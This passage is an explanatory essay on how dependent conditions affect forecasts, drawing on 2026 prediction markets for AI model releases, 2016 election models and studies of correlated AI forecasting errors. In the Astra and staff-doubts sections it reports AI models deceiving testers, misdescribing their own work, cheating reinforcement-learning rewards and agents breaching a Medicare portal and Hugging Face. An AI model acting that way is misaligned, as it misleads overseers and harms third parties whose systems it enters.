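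There were good reasons for the warning to move the Astra forecast only a little. OpenAI had already built the model, so one condition was settled. The safety concern made the tests and management's schedule less certain, and perhaps made a government order more likely. But OpenAI was still describing Astra as its next major model, and nearly eight weeks remained until the end of September. The model's strong cyber skills also suggested that it was good enough to sell.

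OpenAI's warning may also have affected the forecast for another developer. Orrery (2026) shows the odds that Anthropic would release its next Mythos-class model by 15 September falling by 5.5 points, to 40%, in the 24 hours to the morning of 8 August. A fall on the day after the warning is what we would expect if the same conditions affected both companies. But the same page shows no recent trades and a wide gap between buyers' and sellers' prices, so the fall may only reflect one person withdrawing an offer.

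### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

The next model in the line did not reach the public. Polymarket opened a contract on its release on 4 September, the day after the GPT-6 roll-out began. An early copy of Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026) gives 29% for a release by 31 October and 74% by the end of the year. Traders had put only one dollar in total into the contract, so those figures mostly reflect whatever prices somebody had offered when it opened, rather than a forecast.

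On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model was more deceptive in testing than its predecessor and sometimes described its own work inaccurately. It had improved in other ways, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was less lazy.

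No price from after the announcement is available to compare with the 29%. The October probability should have fallen to nearly zero, since a required condition had failed. The year-end contract was harder to judge because any later Astra model would also have counted. Its probability depended on how much of the failure was specific to this model and how much came from the way OpenAI trains all Astra models.

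Evidence for a shared problem came quickly. Stanciuc lists two earlier incidents, in which OpenAI's agents got into an Australian Medicare portal in June and breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Stanciuc also reports that the company had suspended training that lets its most capable models use tools. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) dates the pause in training and evaluation from 20 September to 1 October. It also reports that on 18 November OpenAI said it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour while a model is still in training. The failed tests, the training pause and the stricter standard affected the schedule, the safety tests and management's decision for every later model, so it was right to lower the year-end forecast as well.

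The case also shows that forecasters can read too much into one success. GPT-6 Astra had passed OpenAI's tests after a public scare. Anyone who took that as proof that the company would find a way to release the next model was wrong within 25 days.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government's order against Fable 5 came three days after Anthropic released the model, so it affected only forecasts about continued access to the model and about later models.

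*Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (2026), an article in the Brazilian sports newspaper Lance!, explains that the order barred foreigners from using both Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone for a time. In the same month, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before the general public. A customer counting on OpenAI as a backup for Anthropic would have found that the same government was delaying both. This is better evidence of a common cause across developers than anything in the market prices.

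Traders began betting on the model's return almost at once. Polymarket (2026) recorded 370 traders and $53,000 of trading on when US customers would get Fable 5 back. According to Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 17?*, the contract with the earliest known deadline resolved as no. A similar contract on Mythos 5, in Orrery's *Will Claude Mythos 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?*, resolved as yes. None of these pages shows the odds from the days after the order, so we cannot tell whether traders expected the suspension to last weeks or months.

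Forecasts for the next model of this class exist from before and after the suspension. On 10 June, two days before the order, Polymarket's *Next Mythos-Class Model released by…?* (2026) gave 47% for a public release by 31 July, 63% by 31 August and 81% by 30 September. The midpoint of the last two suggests about 72% for a release by 15 September. By 8 August the price for that deadline was 40%, so the probability seems to have fallen by about 32 points after the government intervened.

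The passage of time without a release can explain almost all of that fall. The June prices implied about a 51% chance of a release by 8 August, and none had come. Of the 49 points of probability that remained for all later dates, 21 (72 minus 51) were for the five weeks to 15 September. Someone who had learned nothing since 10 June except that there had been no release by 8 August should therefore have put the chance at 43% (21 divided by 49). The market price was 40%.

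Based on these prices, the suspension, the return, OpenAI's warning and everything else that happened in those two months account for at most the remaining 3 points. The suspension may have been one reason why no model appeared by 8 August, in which case the missed dates are part of its effect. The prices are also very rough, since traders had put only $492 into the whole June market and $3 into the July deadline. But any comparison of two prices for a fixed deadline needs this correction first, because such a price falls as time passes even without news.

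The next model in this class, Fable 5.1, came out one day after the June traders' August deadline.

### Whether Fable counted as Mythos

A sentence in the rules may have caused the largest movement in the Mythos markets. In March 2026, *Fortune* revealed from leaked data that Anthropic had a model called Mythos and worried that it was too powerful to release at once. According to Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull’arrivo di Claude Mythos*, Polymarket opened a market on 27 March on when Anthropic would release Mythos or a model with all the features in the leak, and traders bet nearly $3 million.

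On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which belongs to the Mythos family but has a different name and more limits on what it will do. Shortly afterwards Polymarket added a condition to its market that a model would count if it had "Mythos" in its official name or if Anthropic officially described it as "Mythos-class" or similar.

People who had bet on other dates were furious and argued that Fable was much more limited than the model in the leak, so the event they had bet on had not happened. The case for Polymarket is that the question had always allowed for a model under another name, and that Anthropic itself placed Fable in the Mythos class. The case against it is that the original rule required all the leaked features, and that a clarification made after the release helps one group of traders at the expense of another. The traders' complaint about the timing is hard to answer, because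 even if the new sentence was a fair reading of the old rule, nobody could have used it when betting in April.

Polymarket's later contracts use the broad reading. One describes Fable 5 as "also known as" Claude Mythos, and Polymarket (2026) calls it a Mythos-class model in the rules for the next release. The only sign of how the original dispute ended is in Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by July 31, 2026?* (2026), which shows the price reaching 100 cents about a day before the deadline, up 13.5 points in 24 hours. If those figures are right, then seven weeks after Fable's release traders still saw a 13% or 14% chance that it would not count as a Mythos model.

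In mid-August, when Polymarket's contract had gone to 100%, Lance! found Kalshi's contract on a public Mythos release before 2027 at about 17%. Both prices were reasonable, because Kalshi's contract required a public product and Fable did not meet that requirement. A forecaster who averaged the two prices to get a more reliable estimate would have reached about 58%, which is not a meaningful probability under either exchange's rules.

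The other cases should be read with this in mind. If a researcher plotted Polymarket's Mythos price in June and found a jump on the 9th, part of the jump would come from the launch of Fable and part from the added sentence. Neither would be evidence that Anthropic had become more willing to release its most powerful model. The price also depended on the question's wording, which was decided by people who worked for neither the developer nor the government.

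Polymarket was more careful with Astra. Its rules count any model with that name, and also a model under a new name if OpenAI or credible reporting confirms that it is the same one. This clause is in place before anyone bets, though people could still dispute whether a model is the same one, since a company can change it between the announcement and the launch.

### A shock that faded

Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given to an American company. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets, reported how two markets moved afterward. On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion during the year fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. On another site, a contract meant to track the company's future stock market value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion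 and returned to $550 billion within a day or two.

These forecasts are about a company's value, so they bear on deployment only indirectly. But the label threatened conditions that a release needs. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at first wrote that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft have military contracts, and Anthropic rents much of its computing capacity from them. Under that reading, the order would have cut off chips for training and serving a model, as well as a large share of the company's funding.

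Anthropic read the label much more narrowly, as requiring military contractors to stop using its products only on their military contracts. Astral Codex Ten reports that most lawyers who commented agreed, and that markets gave the label only a 28% chance of surviving an appeal. The column estimates that Anthropic could lose about 5% of its business from government contracts and perhaps another 5% from contractors. It adds that the dispute was good publicity, since Anthropic's app rose from 120th in Apple's store in January to first.

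The column concludes that the label had no effect. That fits the second contract but not quite the first. When the first contract was at 90%, the chance of missing $500 billion was 10%. That chance rose to 24% and fell back only to 17%, so traders still thought failure was 1.7 times as likely as before the label. If the company's chance stayed at 90% in the cases where the label was overturned, the price of 83% implies a chance of about 65% in the cases where it remained. Traders thought the label would probably not last but would hurt the company if it did.

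The initial drop may have been a sensible response to what people knew on the first day, when only Hegseth's version was available. If an event has an alarming reading and a mild one, and the mild one then gains support, a forecast should fall and then partly recover, as this one did when it dropped 14 points and regained 7. The partial recovery doesn't mean that forecasters should ignore such shocks.

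Anthropic ended up far above the threshold. In late October, CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reported a Reuters estimate that its stock market listing could value it at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. In early November, prices in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* (2026) implied about a 2% chance of a value below $1.25 trillion. The company grew so much during the year that its growth would have hidden the label's effect even if that effect had been real.

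### Training pauses and staff doubts

By autumn, traders were betting on whether developers would stop training altogether. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported that on 10 October traders put the chance of Anthropic doing so by the end of the month at 40%. OpenAI had ended its own pause nine days earlier. There is no earlier price for comparison, but the site remarked that investors had considered such a pause a fringe idea a few months before.

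In late November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model. This probably would not have satisfied the October contract, because the announcement came a month late and the delayed run had not begun. If nothing else counted, traders who said 40% were not necessarily wrong, since an event with a 40% chance more often than not doesn't happen. But for somebody forecasting that model's release, the delay matters as much as a pause would have, and a contract that counts only a "pause" could resolve as no even if the release slipped by six weeks or more.

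The announcement could also affect every developer directly. Vedomosti's *Anthropic отложила обучение новой модели Claude до января 2027 года* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before any company uses a more powerful model to build the next generation. He also said that governments should be able to halt training when safety measures fall behind. If the United States adopted this waiting period, the forecast probability of deployment within three months might drop to almost zero, while the probability of deployment by 2030 would hardly change.

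Reports differ on whether Anthropic has already adopted a smaller proposal in the same essay. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) says that Anthropic has introduced a 14-day period after training in which it does not use a new model to speed up further development. Vedomosti describes a two-week pause of this kind as Amodei's suggestion. A forecaster should add two weeks to the schedule if the pause is already in place, but if it is a suggestion, the essay is only evidence about what management might do.

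A week earlier, on 24 November, the news site Axios had cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their unreleased models could safely go to the public. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Both companies replied that they were willing to slow down, and Infobae notes that neither had announced an end to public releases.

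The report is relevant to several conditions at once because the two companies share a technical problem. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for passing tests, and the sources said more capable models get better at cheating to win the reward. Researchers had also relied on reading a model's written reasoning, which the sources said had become less complete and sometimes false. If this is right, both developers will find it harder to pass honest safety tests, and if one fails, the other is less likely to make up for it. The political condition also changed. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes two members of Congress who called for oversight or action on the day the story appeared.

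No published release odds from the days after the report have come to light. Yeni Şafak's *Models seen as too powerful to release* gives none. Like the other two articles, it relays Axios, so the three count as one piece of evidence. The closest thing to a market reaction is a fall in Anthropic's shares, which IBTimes UK, citing Yahoo Finance, says dropped below their original sale price for the first time that morning, before the market opened. No evidence links the fall to the report. A congressman quoted in the same article compared the story with "the news from Nvidia yesterday", so investors in AI companies had at least one other piece of news to react to.

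Much of the November story was already known. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a letter asking the US government to help create ways of regulating the pace of development, and OpenAI had already cancelled one release. Forecasters who had taken those events into account had less reason to revise their release forecasts. The new information was that people inside both companies doubted whether a solution existed. This justified a larger revision to forecasts for the most capable future models than to forecasts for an ordinary update to a current model.

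### Why such cases prove little

I found most of these cases through news reports, which cover events that seem important, so events that drew no attention, or that everyone expected to matter but didn't, are mostly missing. The Pentagon's label is included only because a columnist was struck by how little effect it had. To estimate how much a typical event moves a forecast, a researcher would have to list the events before looking up the prices.

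Prices also move a lot for no visible reason. On 25 April, months before anybody had heard of Astra, Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?* (2026) showed odds of 57% after a one-day fall of 14.5 points on $141 of trading. That fall was larger than the 13.5-point fall in August that coincided with OpenAI's warning. Another contract, Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?* (2026), had less than $11 of trading since it opened, and buyers and sellers were 20 cents apart, so the quoted 21% could as easily have been 12% or 30%.

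An event's effect on a forecast is hard to isolate because other news arrives at the same time. OpenAI announced Astra, together with a set of advances in mathematics, six days before it warned about the model, and the announcement made a quick release look more likely. The Pentagon's label brought Anthropic both a legal fight and many new customers in the same weekend. With only one price a day, or one projection a year in the nuclear case, these effects cannot be separated. Prices from the minutes around an announcement would help, and the exchanges have them, but few published accounts use them.

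The outcomes also cannot show which forecast was better. GPT-6 Astra was released before 30 September, but that result is only 1.08 times as probable under a forecast of 78% as under one of 72%. Even for forecasts as far apart as the invented 62% and 27%, the ratio for a single release is 2.3. The balance test does not help with one case either, because it requires knowing what the forecast would have been if the event had not happened.

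The six AI cases also overlap, so they amount to fewer than six separate tests. They come from two companies in the same country within about ten months, and several share the Hugging Face breach, the public alarm and the same government as factors. Forecasters who handled all six well may have made only one correct judgment, about conditions in 2026. The robotaxi and nuclear cases add more independent evidence than their number suggests, because they involve other industries, regulators and years, but neither has the before-and-after odds needed to judge how well anyone revised their forecasts.

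## Checking whether a forecast has handled dependence

A published forecast often gives only a total and perhaps a list of conditions. Someone deciding whether to trust it should ask four questions, in this order:

1. Does the forecaster state conditional probabilities?
2. Do the figures obey the laws of probability?
3. How far does the total move when the assumed dependence changes?
4. Which single event would change the total most, and did the forecaster name it in advance?

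A reader can answer the first two questions from the published figures, but usually needs the model itself or a reply from the forecaster to answer the other two.

### What to look for in the figures

Multiplying the listed probabilities shows how the forecaster combined them. If the product matches the stated total, the probabilities need to be conditional, and the forecaster should say whether they are, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did for their ten steps.

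Some combinations of probabilities are impossible. Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 70% chance of passing its safety tests, a 95% chance of release if it passes, and a 60% chance of release overall. The first two figures imply a 66.5% chance that the model passes and is released, so the overall chance of release must be at least that high. The overall probability must also lie between the probability of release if a given event happens and the probability if it doesn't.

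A forecast can obey these laws and still ignore dependence. The 44% total for the invented release, for example, ignores dependence but lies well inside the Fréchet bounds. The reader therefore also needs to know how much the total changes when the assumption about dependence changes. In the invented release, a correlation of 0.5 raised the total from 44% to 60%. A forecaster who can't give a second figure like this probably hasn't modelled dependence at all.

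It helps to ask for the same comparison after bad news. In the example with three developers, wrongly assuming independence throughout changed the total by only 3 points before the scandal but 32 points after it.

A forecaster who names the most important event should also give its probability and the revised total if it happens, for example "a national scandal, which is 12% likely, would lower the forecast to 27%". Stating this in advance lets anyone check it later, whereas an explanation given only after the event could fit any model.

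### The 2016 presidential forecasts

The 2016 US presidential election is a good test of these checks, because several forecasters gave probabilities for the same outcome using nearly the same polls. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes, and most states give all of theirs to the statewide winner.

FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's forecasting website, gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of beating Hillary Clinton. Votamatic's model gave him 12%, according to its article *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016), and the news site HuffPost gave him 2%. Trump won, carrying Florida, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan, where the polls had put Clinton ahead.

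These forecasters agreed on who was leading. As Votamatic explains, FiveThirtyEight trusted the polls less, which pulled its forecast towards 50%. In particular, it allowed for the polls to be wrong in the same direction everywhere. Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) describes this as a random bias affecting every state, with a standard deviation that FiveThirtyEight seemed to put at about 2%.

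The effect of such a bias is easiest to see in the three northern states that surprised people most. According to Chance's *Epic Fail?*, FiveThirtyEight's polls-only forecast gave Trump a 21.1% chance in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin. He would win all three 0.8% of the time if the results were independent, but about 9% of the time in the one-factor model with a score correlation of 0.75.

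A shared error also makes each state's result less certain. HuffPost gave Clinton more than 99% in each of the same three states, before allowing for national trends. The gap between the two forecasts therefore came from the probabilities for individual states as well as the dependence between states, and a larger shared error would have changed both.

### How one setting produced 98%

At least two of the failed models included the correlation between states, contrary to what people often say, but they assumed too small a shared error.

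Sam Wang ran a forecasting site called the Princeton Election Consortium. Two days before the 2016 US presidential election, he explained in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* (Wang, 2016) how he had arrived at a 98% or 99% probability that Clinton would win. He first combined the state polls into a single margin, defined as how far all of them would have to move in the same direction to make the race a toss-up. He then estimated how far the polls as a whole might miss on election day. He assumed that this shared error followed a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which makes large misses more likely than a normal distribution does.

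Wang's final margin was 2.2 points, and Wang (2016), in *Final Projections 2016*, gave Clinton 93% after raising the shared error to 1.1 points. The same formula gives these results for other settings:

| Assumed shared error | Clinton's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99% |
| 1.1 points | 93% |
| 2 points | 82% |
| 4 points | 69% |

FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a 71% chance of winning. After the election, Wang estimated that FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to a shared error of about four points, while his own forecast at the Princeton Election Consortium had assumed less than one. This difference can explain nearly the whole gap between the two forecasts. Wang had set his value months earlier, when it seemed a minor parameter.

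HuffPost ran 10 million simulated elections and made the state results move together as they had between 1932 and 2012. It estimated how large a nationwide polling error could be from the uncertainty in its average of national polls, with an allowance for undecided voters. But an average of many polls can look precise even if they all share the same bias.

HuffPost's forecaster later conceded that Silver had been "absolutely correct" about the possibility of errors in one direction, but maintained in the same article that the model's structure was sound and the polls were wrong. That defence is only partly convincing, because the model included an assumption about how likely the polls were to all be wrong together.

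It would have been much more useful to ask how much a shared error would change the overall probability than to ask whether the models included dependence, since both forecasters could have said yes to that. Wang had published the answer before the vote. He showed that a shared error of five points would bring his forecast close to FiveThirtyEight's, then dismissed an error that large as having no precedent in the data. A reader could have seen that the 98% depended on this judgement.

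Naming the decisive event in advance didn't protect the forecasters either. Votamatic warned in its final forecast that "a large and consistent polling error could make the difference for Trump", but argued that such errors were rare, citing 2012, when Barack Obama beat his polls in eight of 15 close states and his opponent beat his own in the other seven. One year without a large shared error is weak evidence of how large the error can be. Analysts of mortgage securities had made a similar mistake before 2008.

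### What one election can show

FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 29% chance of winning and HuffPost gave him 2%, so his victory was 14.5 times as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast. That is strong evidence that FiveThirtyEight's model was better than HuffPost's. FiveThirtyEight's likelihood ratio over Votamatic, which gave him 12%, is only 2.4, which is weak evidence.

The election result can't show that FiveThirtyEight's 29% was the right number. A person who knew nothing about politics and said 50% would have scored better, having given the actual outcome 1.7 times the probability that FiveThirtyEight did.

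State results add detail but little independent evidence. *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times* (2016), a post on the data science blog of the clothing company Stitch Fix, compares FiveThirtyEight with the Princeton Election Consortium. Both picked the same winner in every state and got five states wrong. Five was the most likely number of errors under FiveThirtyEight's probabilities and at the high end of the reasonable range under Princeton's. This comparison also favours FiveThirtyEight, though Stitch Fix concludes that the difference was smaller than people might think.

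The direction of the errors is more informative about dependence. Votamatic found that nearly all of them were in Trump's favour, and his margin averaged 5 points better across all states than the polls had implied. One election can therefore show that the states shared an error that year. But it gives only one observation of that shared error, so estimating the error's usual size takes many elections. Simply Statistics makes the same point about FiveThirtyEight's bias term, whose variability has to be estimated from historical data.

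### How later models treated the shared error

For 2020, Wang changed one line of code so that the shared error could never fall below two points. He wrote on the Princeton Election Consortium site that this setting would have given Clinton a 68% chance in 2016. However, that calculation used a margin of 1.1 points, while the margin he published on election day was 2.2. With the published margin, a two-point error gives her an 82% chance, still much higher than FiveThirtyEight's forecast.

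Wang also decided to put less emphasis on probabilities. He argued that readers can see at once how uncertain the race is from "a lead of two percentage points, plus or minus two". The science magazine Nautilus similarly objected to publishing a probability that swings widely with small changes in the correlated error. Their complaint is fair when the forecaster publishes only the probability. But somebody deciding whether to build a factory or hire staff needs a probability, so publishing it with a table like the one above is more useful.

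*Concerns with our Economist election forecast* compares *The Economist*'s 2020 forecast with FiveThirtyEight's, state by state. The central estimates were mostly close, but FiveThirtyEight gave very wide ranges for some states with few polls, such as Hawaii and Vermont. The width of these ranges doesn't show how strongly a model links the states. Much of the uncertainty cancels out in the national total if each state's errors are independent, but not if the states share them. To tell which, a reader needs the simulated elections, or at least a candidate's chance of winning one state given a loss in another.

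### Scoring the combinations

Most scoring systems score each question separately, so they can't distinguish between forecasters who agree on the probability of each condition but disagree about how the conditions depend on each other. To detect that difference, a scoring system must also score the probability each forecaster gave to the combination of outcomes that occurred.

Suppose Ann and Ben both give the invented developer an 85% chance of finishing its model and an 85% chance that the model would pass its tests. Ann uses the two-climate model, while Ben assumes independence. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so a lower score is better.

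| Outcome | Ann's probability | Ben's probability | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 76.25% | 72.25% | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Only the first holds | 8.75% | 12.75% | 2.44 | 2.06 |
| Only the second holds | 8.75% | 12.75% | 2.44 | 2.06 |
| Both fail | 6.25% | 2.25% | 2.77 | 3.79 |

Ann and Ben always get identical scores when each condition is scored separately. When the combination is scored, Ann does better if the conditions hold or fail together, and Ben does better if they differ. If Ann's model is right, her average score will be 0.81 and Ben's will be 0.85.

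This difference is small, so detecting it takes many cases. After 20 unrelated pairs of conditions, the expected evidence for Ann amounts to a likelihood ratio of only about 2. After 100 pairs it is about 50, but few forecasters of AI releases or nuclear plants will ever have that many pairs.

The whole table always gets a score because one of the four combinations must occur, whereas a platform cancels a conditional question if its assumption proves false.

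Economists have compared forecasts of quantities such as growth and inflation in this way. Mogliani and Odendahl (2025), in *Density Forecast Transformations*, combined separate forecasts for successive months or quarters into forecasts for longer periods. One version assumed the periods were independent, and the other linked them with a Gaussian copula fitted to past forecast errors. Both versions used the same individual forecasts, so any difference in their scores came from how they handled dependence.

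In a theoretical example with 12 months of fairly persistent growth, using a copula to allow for dependence improved accuracy by about 7% on an overall measure and by 15% to 18% on measures that emphasise extreme results. The copula version also did better on real American data for inflation and economic growth. A forecaster's treatment of dependence is thus easiest to judge from predictions for unusually good and bad periods, which also have the fewest observations.

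### How many tests a track record contains

A forecaster may claim to have answered 50 questions about AI releases and to have been right about as often as expected. If the answers share causes, 50 questions contain much less evidence than 50 unrelated ones. The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would give the same precision:

*n*ₑ = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

- *n* is the number of questions.
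- *r* is the average correlation between any two outcomes.
- *n*ₑ is the effective sample size.

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which for *n* independent outcomes is the variance of one outcome divided by *n*. Positive correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*, so the average is only as precise as one from a smaller independent sample.

In the two-climate example, the correlation between conditions, *r*, is about 0.31. Fifty such conditions, all settled in the same year, provide about as much information as 3 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent conditions can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, or about 3.2.

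A forecaster who gives each of the 50 conditions an 85% probability will look wrong in any single year, even though the figure is correct. The forecaster will seem too cautious in a permissive year, when about 95% of the conditions hold, and far too confident in a restrictive year, when about 45% do. The standard error of the share that hold is 20 points, compared with 5 points if the conditions were independent.

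The same 50 questions are more informative when they are spread over time. If five fall in each of ten years, and each year's climate is drawn independently, they are worth about 22 independent questions. A reader should therefore check how many separate years, countries and industries a track record covers before counting its questions.

Gelman and Morris (2020) faced this problem with their own forecast in *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election*. The results in most states fell inside their 95% ranges, but they attributed this to luck. If Joe Biden had done slightly better, all 50 would have fallen inside, and if he had done slightly worse, many would have fallen outside. They warned readers not to judge the forecast as if the states were 50 independent tests.

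### Why agreement can be weak support

The 2016 forecasts also show why agreement among forecasters may add little evidence. Every poll-based model gave Clinton the same set of states, and Votamatic observes that "every model was wrong in the same way". The different models all depended on the same polls.

The nearly 1,400 state polls Votamatic used also provided less separate evidence than that many polls with unrelated errors would have. A rerun of the model after the election, without the two firms that had supplied 29% of the polls, gave nearly the same results. Much of the industry shared the bias, so averaging across more firms could not remove it.

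The formula for effective sample size also applies here, with *n* as the number of forecasters and *r* as the correlation between their errors. Ten equally good forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide less information than two independent ones. A reader should find out what each forecaster knew that the others didn't before treating their agreement as confirmation. If all ten started from the same market price or news report, counting their forecasts separately is another form of double counting.

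### Correlated errors among AI models

People now ask several AI models for forecasts or judgements and treat their agreement as a check. Three studies from 2026 suggest caution, though they measure different things.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and Spiro describes them as effectively a single oracle with some noise.

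That description is too strong, because each model's error is calculated from the same outcome. If one person answers 50% to every question and another answers 40%, their errors have a correlation of exactly 1, although neither has any information or any bias that varies between questions. The figure of 0.77 does show that averaging the three models would remove little of their error, but it doesn't separate the error due to shared mistakes from the error due to events that nobody could have predicted.

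Some of the error was avoidable, since the models' Brier scores ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, while Metaculus users' combined forecast scored a better 0.084. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes". Spiro found no clear sign that people on Metaculus had started to copy such biases after ChatGPT's release, but the test was too small to rule out a modest effect. The three models were old by 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to their successors.

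Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, avoided the problem of the shared outcome. They had 28 language models cast a total of 174,384 votes to approve or reject items with known answers, such as factual claims, solutions to maths problems and computer programs. They measured the correlation separately for items that deserved approval and items that didn't, so a shared right answer could not produce the correlation.

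Among openly available models from different families, the average correlation between underlying scores was about 0.6 for both kinds of item. Asking the same model repeatedly was almost useless, with a median correlation of 1.00. In the one-factor Gaussian model, this puts a limit on what voting can achieve:

Lowest possible error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) ÷ √ρ)

Here *p* is the chance that one judge is right, ρ is the correlation between scores, and Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, turns a probability back into a score. If each judge is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, a majority vote will be wrong about 14% of the time even with an unlimited number of judges, compared with 20% for a single judge.

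Li and Hai estimated the correlations on half the items and used them to predict how committees would perform on the other half. Their model explained 97% of the variation in the committees' losses, compared with 84% for a model that assumed independence. When they used the models to decide how many votes an approval should need, most of the improvement over simple majority voting came from weighing how serious different mistakes would be, and about 18% came from allowing for dependence. These were judgements about existing facts and programs, so the correlation for forecasts could be higher or lower.

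Agreement can also look informative when it only identifies easy questions. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) studied 928 forecasts of price changes over about three months, covering 232 assets such as shares and cryptocurrencies. Seven AI advisors with different investment approaches made each forecast on a commercial platform. Their average forecast missed by 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases where they agreed most closely, and by 21.1 where they disagreed most.

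This seems to show that agreement signals reliability, but simply predicting no price change gave nearly the same pattern, with errors of 9.9 and 21.2 points. The advisors agreed about stable assets, which are easier to forecast by any method. Over all 928 cases they did no better than the prediction of no change. All seven ran on versions of Google's Gemini, and the four forecasting periods overlapped, so the study says little about advisors built on different models or about other market conditions. (Ramdowar works for the platform, but the result does not flatter it.)

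The comparison with a simple baseline is also useful for deployment forecasts. Five forecasters may all give a minor software update a 95% chance of release, and all be right, because developers release nearly every minor update. A reader could infer little from their agreement about how well they would forecast a disputed release.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it usually means |
|---|---|
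| The total equals the product of the conditions' marginal probabilities | The forecaster assumed independence |
| The forecaster says that the model includes correlation but doesn't say how much | The shared error may be too small to matter |
| A small change in one setting moves the total from 98% to 80% | The confidence comes from that setting and not from the evidence |
| The estimate of dependence comes from a few quiet years | The forecast understates the chance that many conditions fail together |
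| After a major event, the forecaster changes only one condition | The forecaster has treated a common cause as a local problem |
| The forecaster names the decisive event only after it happens | Nobody can tell whether the forecast allowed for it |
| A long track record covers one year or one industry | It contains only a few independent tests |
| Several forecasters agree but rely on the same sources | Their agreement is close to a single piece of evidence |
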